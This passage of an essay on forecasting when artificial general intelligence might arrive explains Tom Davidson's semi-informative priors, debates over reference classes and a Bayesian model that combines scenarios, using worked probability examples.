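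Davidson thinks these figures are too high, because the same rule gives a 50 percent chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91 percent in the first ten. Counting in months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99 percent. Anyone in 1956 who knew how long ambitious research usually takes would have rejected all three figures. Davidson's shorter *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* notes that the rule would make the same predictions about building a ladder to the Moon or touching a goat. The rule does no better with faster-than-light travel, giving a 38 percent chance of success by 2100 if every year since Einstein's 1905 theory counts as a failed attempt.

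### Davidson's version

Davidson keeps the method but replaces the 50 percent with a first-year chance $p$ that he takes from history. In effect, he adds one imaginary success and $1/p-1$ imaginary failures. After $n$ failed years, the chance for the next year is

$$\frac{1}{1/p+n}$$

This is a hazard rate, the chance that something happens in the next year given that it hasn't happened yet. Multiplying the yearly chances of failure gives the chance of success within the next $k$ years:

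$$\frac{k}{1/p+n-1+k}$$

With no failures yet, a first-year chance of $p=1/100$ gives the project an even chance of succeeding within 99 years.

The table applies the formula to AI at the end of 2026, after 70 failed years, with the highest and lowest values of $p$ that Davidson favours.

| | $p=1/100$ | $p=1/1000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by the end of 2026, judged in 1956 | 41% | 6.5% |
| Chance in 2027 | 0.59% | 0.09% |
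| Chance by the end of 2036 | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Chance by the end of 2100 | 30% | 6.5% |

Seventy years of failure cut the estimated yearly chance of AGI by 41 percent for someone who started at 1/100, but by only 7 percent for someone who started at 1/1000. A person who expected the work to take a thousand years learns little from the first seventy. Davidson concludes that a very low forecast has to come from a belief that AGI was extremely hard to begin with, or from evidence outside the model, rather than from the long record of failure.

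The start date is debatable too. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objected that talk of a clear-cut "first trial" makes no sense, and called the model useless. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957. Davidson also tried starting in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. With $p=1/100$, this raised his 2021 estimate for 2036 from 8.9 to 12 percent. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, lowered it to 0.2 percent. When he gave ancient years less weight because technology advanced far more slowly then, the estimate rose to between 4 and 5 percent.

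Davidson also counted trials by growth in researchers or compute instead of by year. The number of researchers in a typical field grows by about 4 percent a year, so he counted each 4 percent of growth as one trial. The number of AI researchers was growing by about 11 percent a year, which makes nearly three trials a year. In a separate estimate, he counted each 20 percent rise in the compute used for the largest AI systems as one trial. His central estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 were 4 percent counting years, 8 percent counting researchers and 15 percent counting compute. By the compute measure, the growth from GPT-3 to Anthropic's leading models of 2026 amounts to as many as 32 trials in six years.

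### Where the first-year chance comes from

Davidson set $p$ by comparing AGI with four reference classes.

| Reference class | First-year chance | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious field is trying to build | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) | Most |
| Technology that transforms work and society | At most 1/130 | Some |
| Other major technologies that researchers are pursuing | At most 1/100 | Little |
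| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The limit for transformative technology comes from only two cases, the invention of farming and the Industrial Revolution, adjusted for the faster pace of modern progress. The third class is a check on $p$, which is too high if the same reasoning, applied to everything else scientists are trying to build, predicts many world-changing inventions every decade.

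He chose 1/300, within a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. He then averaged over the different kinds of trial, put some weight on AGI being impossible, and estimated an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 (range 1 to 18 percent) and a 20 percent chance by 2100.

These estimates deliberately ignore what AI systems can do, how they compare with brains and what experts expect. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard only, once a year, how many people were working on AI, how much compute they were using and that nobody had built AGI. Davidson offers the estimates as a starting point for people who have the missing information.

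The omission matters a lot in 2026. Davidson calculated that his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8 to 4.6 percent if AGI hadn't arrived by 2025. Lifland and his colleagues rely on the evidence he left out and expect far faster progress. Someone who finds that evidence weak should be closer to Davidson's estimate.

A base rate can fail when the method changes, as it did in the mathematics class. The chance of 1/170 a year for each open problem came from people working by hand, and it implies that about three of any 500 problems should be solved in a year. OpenAI's October 2026 release covered 90 of the top 500 at once.

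Base rates can also miss the effect of a discovery in another field. Suppose a forecaster in 1895 had estimated the chance of making gold from another metal, starting from a first-year chance of 1/300 and counting a thousand years of failure by alchemists. The formula gives a 3.4 percent chance of success by 1941, when physicists did it. Their success doesn't prove the forecast wrong, but a forecaster using only the alchemists' record would have had no reason to raise it when Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896.

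### What the reviewers objected to

Three academic reviews accompany Davidson's report. Robin Hanson's *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) begins with the problem of papers whose key assumptions are scattered, so readers have to dig for them. That worry is fair here, because the answer depends mostly on $p$, and Davidson says others would have chosen a different value. The reviewers suggested further reference classes, including immortality, teleportation, mind control and cheap gold from lead, as well as flight and the computer.

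In his reply to the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, Davidson defends treating research as a series of independent trials with the same chance of success each time. Real projects go through stages, which makes success in the first years nearly impossible, and the simple model ignores this. But when Davidson modeled research as several steps that must be completed in order, the yearly chance after about 50 years was within a factor of two of the simple model's. The results are close because neither model specifies how many steps remain, so there might be only one left.

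The forecast depends on how many breakthroughs remain. Davidson considered a case in which researchers have been trying to make several separate breakthroughs since 1956, using Laplace's generous 50 percent chance of making each one in the first year. If one remained in 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 20 percent. With two it was 4 percent, and with three 0.8 percent. These figures assume that the breakthroughs are independent, so that making one gives no reason to think the others are easier. Davidson calls that assumption aggressive, and in AI the same advance often helps with several problems at once.

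Another reviewer objected to giving a single probability. Averaging several forecasts into one hides how unsure the forecaster is, which people may need to know when deciding what to do. Someone might sensibly prepare for early AGI because one credible forecast in five predicts it, even if the average puts it far away.

### The comparisons as reference classes

Comparing AI to flight puts it among the things that nature did first and engineers later managed too. Engineers haven't matched everything nature does, though. Stars run on fusion, but there is still no fusion power station. Salamanders regrow lost legs, but no surgeon can make a person's leg grow back. Comparing AI to faster-than-light travel puts it among the things that people can imagine but don't know how to do. Flying to the Moon and making gold from other metals were once in that class, and people have since done both.

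A forecaster who fills a reference class only with cases that suit the argument assumes the answer. "Inventions that people called impossible but that worked" has a success rate of 100 percent, and "dreams that never came true" has a rate of zero, but nobody can know whether AI belongs to either class until the question is settled. A usable class selects cases by facts that people knew beforehand, such as whether nature provides an example or whether a funded field is working on the problem. It must also include every case that fits, especially the forgotten failures.

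Davidson admits that his most important class has this weakness. The supporting note, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, lists successes such as powered flight, the atom bomb, antibiotics and the discovery of how DNA works, which took 78 years on average. He chose them because they had succeeded, so he divided his cautious estimate by three to allow for the failures he had left out.

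The yearly success rate of a class is its number of successes divided by its total years of effort. Eleven successes at 78 years each make 858 years, or one success every 78 years. To make the rate three times lower, the list would need another 1,716 years of effort without a success, or about 17 projects that each failed for a century. Nobody has counted the actual number of failed projects.

Some of the start dates are also chosen with hindsight. Davidson counts particle physics from 1895 to 1970, when physicists completed the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles and forces. In 1895 no one knew of the electron, and no physicist was trying to write the Standard Model, whereas AGI was a goal from the beginning. Davidson notes that goals set in advance may succeed less often than open-ended exploration.

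### The case against forecasting by analogy

Some critics think better reference classes wouldn't solve the problem. In his 2008 essay "Failure by Analogy", the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised people who expected artificial neural networks to be intelligent because brains are made of neurons. He argued that resembling something that works is a reason to expect success only if you know which features make the original work. The medieval men who jumped from towers had copied birds' wings without the features that made the wings work.

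The same objection applies to forecasts. Flight followed within about a decade of good engines because engines supplied something aeroplanes needed and other people could find the rest. To infer that AI will follow compute in the same way, a forecaster has to show that compute plays the same part in AI. The evidence for that is scaling laws and tests of AI systems, and a forecaster who has it no longer needs the analogy with flight. Also, any two things are alike in some respect, so a determined writer can find an analogy for any conclusion.

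Neural networks have since done much of what their supporters hoped, which shows that a weak argument can have a true conclusion. The argument was still weak because nobody in 2008 could have used the resemblance to brains to predict which kind of network would succeed or how large it had to be.

The case for base rates is that nobody can avoid them. Suppose a critic rejects all reference classes and puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at one in a thousand, simply because research has failed for 70 years. By Davidson's formula, the critic must have started with a first-year chance of about 1/9,900, which means believing in 1956 that AGI would probably take 9,900 years or more. The critic can defend that belief or point to other evidence, but the forecast still implies a base rate. Detailed reasoning isn't reliably safer, since Newcomb had a mechanism and a geometrical law and was still wrong about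 flight.

Both sides have a point. A broad base rate is a reasonable place to start when little else is known, but forecasters should rely on it less as evidence accumulates about how the particular technology works. By 2026 there is far more of that evidence about AI than there was in 1956.

### Combining the cases

A forecaster who isn't sure what AI lacks doesn't have to choose between a trend and a base rate. Let $q$ be the probability that only an engineering gap remains, and $r$ the probability that AI needs an unknown principle. The remainder, $1-q-r$, is the probability that a law prohibits it. Then the chance of success by date $t$ is

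$$P(t)=q\,F(t)+r\,G(t)$$

$F(t)$ is the chance of success by date $t$ if the gap is one of engineering, and usually comes from extrapolating a trend. $G(t)$ is the chance if a principle is missing, and comes from a base rate for finding the principle and an estimate of the time needed to develop it. The remaining probability is that physical law rules out the device, so it adds nothing to the chance of success.

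This example uses invented numbers to show the method and is not a forecast. It sets $q=0.60$, $r=0.35$ and the remainder to 0.05. For human-level AI, the remainder covers only the possibility that no machine people could build can match the brain, and it should be small because brains already have the ability. For $F$, the example assumes a trend that gives 50 percent by the end of 2030, 80 percent by 2036, 95 percent by 2050 and 99 percent by 2100. For $G$, it uses Davidson's formula with $p=1/100$ and 70 failed years, then allows four years to turn the principle into a working machine, the time fission took. That gives zero by 2030, 3.4 percent by 2036, 11 percent by 2050 and 29 percent by 2100.

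For 2036 the combined chance is

$$0.60\times 0.80+0.35\times 0.034\approx 0.49$$

Nearly all of it comes from the engineering case. The missing-principle case adds only about one percentage point by 2036, but ten by 2100.

### Updating the forecast

Now suppose that critics had named an ability that current methods would never produce, and a system built with those methods acquires it. Say that this had a 60 percent chance of happening if the gap is one of engineering, 20 percent if a principle is missing and 10 percent if a law prohibits human-level AI. Bayes' rule, applied to all three cases at once, gives

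$$q_{\text{new}}=\frac{0.60\times 0.60}{0.60\times 0.60+0.35\times 0.20+0.05\times 0.10}\approx 0.83$$

Suppose next that the trend behind $F$ goes flat for two years. If this had a 10 percent chance in the engineering case and a 40 percent chance in each of the others, $q$ falls back to 0.55. The stall also pushes back the dates the trend predicts, so suppose $F$ falls to 10 percent by 2030, 50 percent by 2036, 85 percent by 2050 and 98 percent by 2100. Two more failed years would hardly change $G$, so it stays the same in the last column.

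| | At the start | After the barrier falls | After the trend stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering gap ($q$) | 60% | 83% | 55% |
| Unknown principle ($r$) | 35% | 16% | 42% |
| Prohibition | 5% | 1% | 3% |
| Success by 2030 | 30% | 41% | 5% |
| Success by 2036 | 49% | 67% | 29% |
| Success by 2050 | 61% | 80% | 51% |
| Success by 2100 | 70% | 87% | 66% |

The chance for 2036 drops by 38 percentage points after the stall. A forecaster who redrew the trend line but kept the old probabilities would lower it by only about 25 points.

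How much an event should change the forecast depends on how differently the three cases predicted it. A barrier is good evidence only if someone named it clearly beforehand, and barriers that still stand must be counted too. The ARC puzzles gave mixed evidence. Bigger language models failed on them, which suggested that scale alone wasn't enough, but a new training method soon succeeded, which suggested that the missing piece was within reach.

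A lack of success so far is also evidence that a goal may be impossible. Davidson tried assigning a 20 percent probability in 1956 to AGI being impossible. By 2020, the lack of AGI had raised that to 23 percent if the first-year chance of success was 1/300, and to 29 percent if it was 1/100. The increase is larger in the second case because success was expected sooner.

Some observations should move the probabilities more than others.

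| Observation | Effect |
|---|---|
| A system gains a missing ability when it gets more compute or data, with no new method | Raises $q$ |
| Someone demonstrates the missing ability in a small or impractical form | Moves probability from $r$ to $q$ |
| Systems with ample compute keep failing at one job, and nobody can say how to do it | Raises $r$ |
| Years of well-funded work on learning from few examples bring no improvement | Raises $r$ |
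| Someone proves, from accepted assumptions, that no computer can do a task that people do | Raises the remainder |
| Machines do the tasks that a supposed law ruled out | Lowers the remainder |
| A famous researcher changes their mind without giving a new reason | Little or none |

### Why the answer is a spread of dates

In the invented example, the trend alone gives an even chance by 2030. The combined forecast reaches 50 percent soon after 2036, 75 percent in about 2157 and 90 percent in about 3040. It never goes above 95 percent because it includes a 5 percent chance that the machine is impossible to build.

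A single date is a poor summary of this forecast. The median is in the late 2030s, but there is a 30 percent chance of success within four years and a 30 percent chance of none this century. The early part of the spread comes from the case where only engineering remains, and the long tail comes from the case where a principle is missing. Hardly any of the probability falls near an average of the two, so planners have to prepare for both. The exact length of the tail isn't meaningful, because it depends on a formula that nobody has tested over a thousand years.

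### The same steps for faster-than-light travel

For faster-than-light travel, $q$ is zero, because no amount of a known quantity gets a craft past the speed of light. Almost all the probability goes to the case where physics prohibits it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 1 percent chance that a usable loophole, such as a warp drive, exists. We can count from Alcubierre's 1994 paper and set the first-year chance at 1/1000, because nobody knows how to make the matter his warp drive needs. Davidson's formula then gives a 6.7 percent chance of success by 2100 if the loophole exists, even with no time allowed for engineering. The combined chance is 0.067 percent, or about one in 1,500, compared with 38 percent from Laplace's rule.

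Evidence of a usable loophole could raise the forecast, but a faster rocket would not. Physicists might show that a faster-than-light bubble could form from ordinary matter without allowing messages into the past. If that result were 20 times as likely with a usable loophole as without one, it would raise the chance that a loophole exists from 1 percent to 17 percent. The chance of faster-than-light travel by 2100 would then be about 1 percent.
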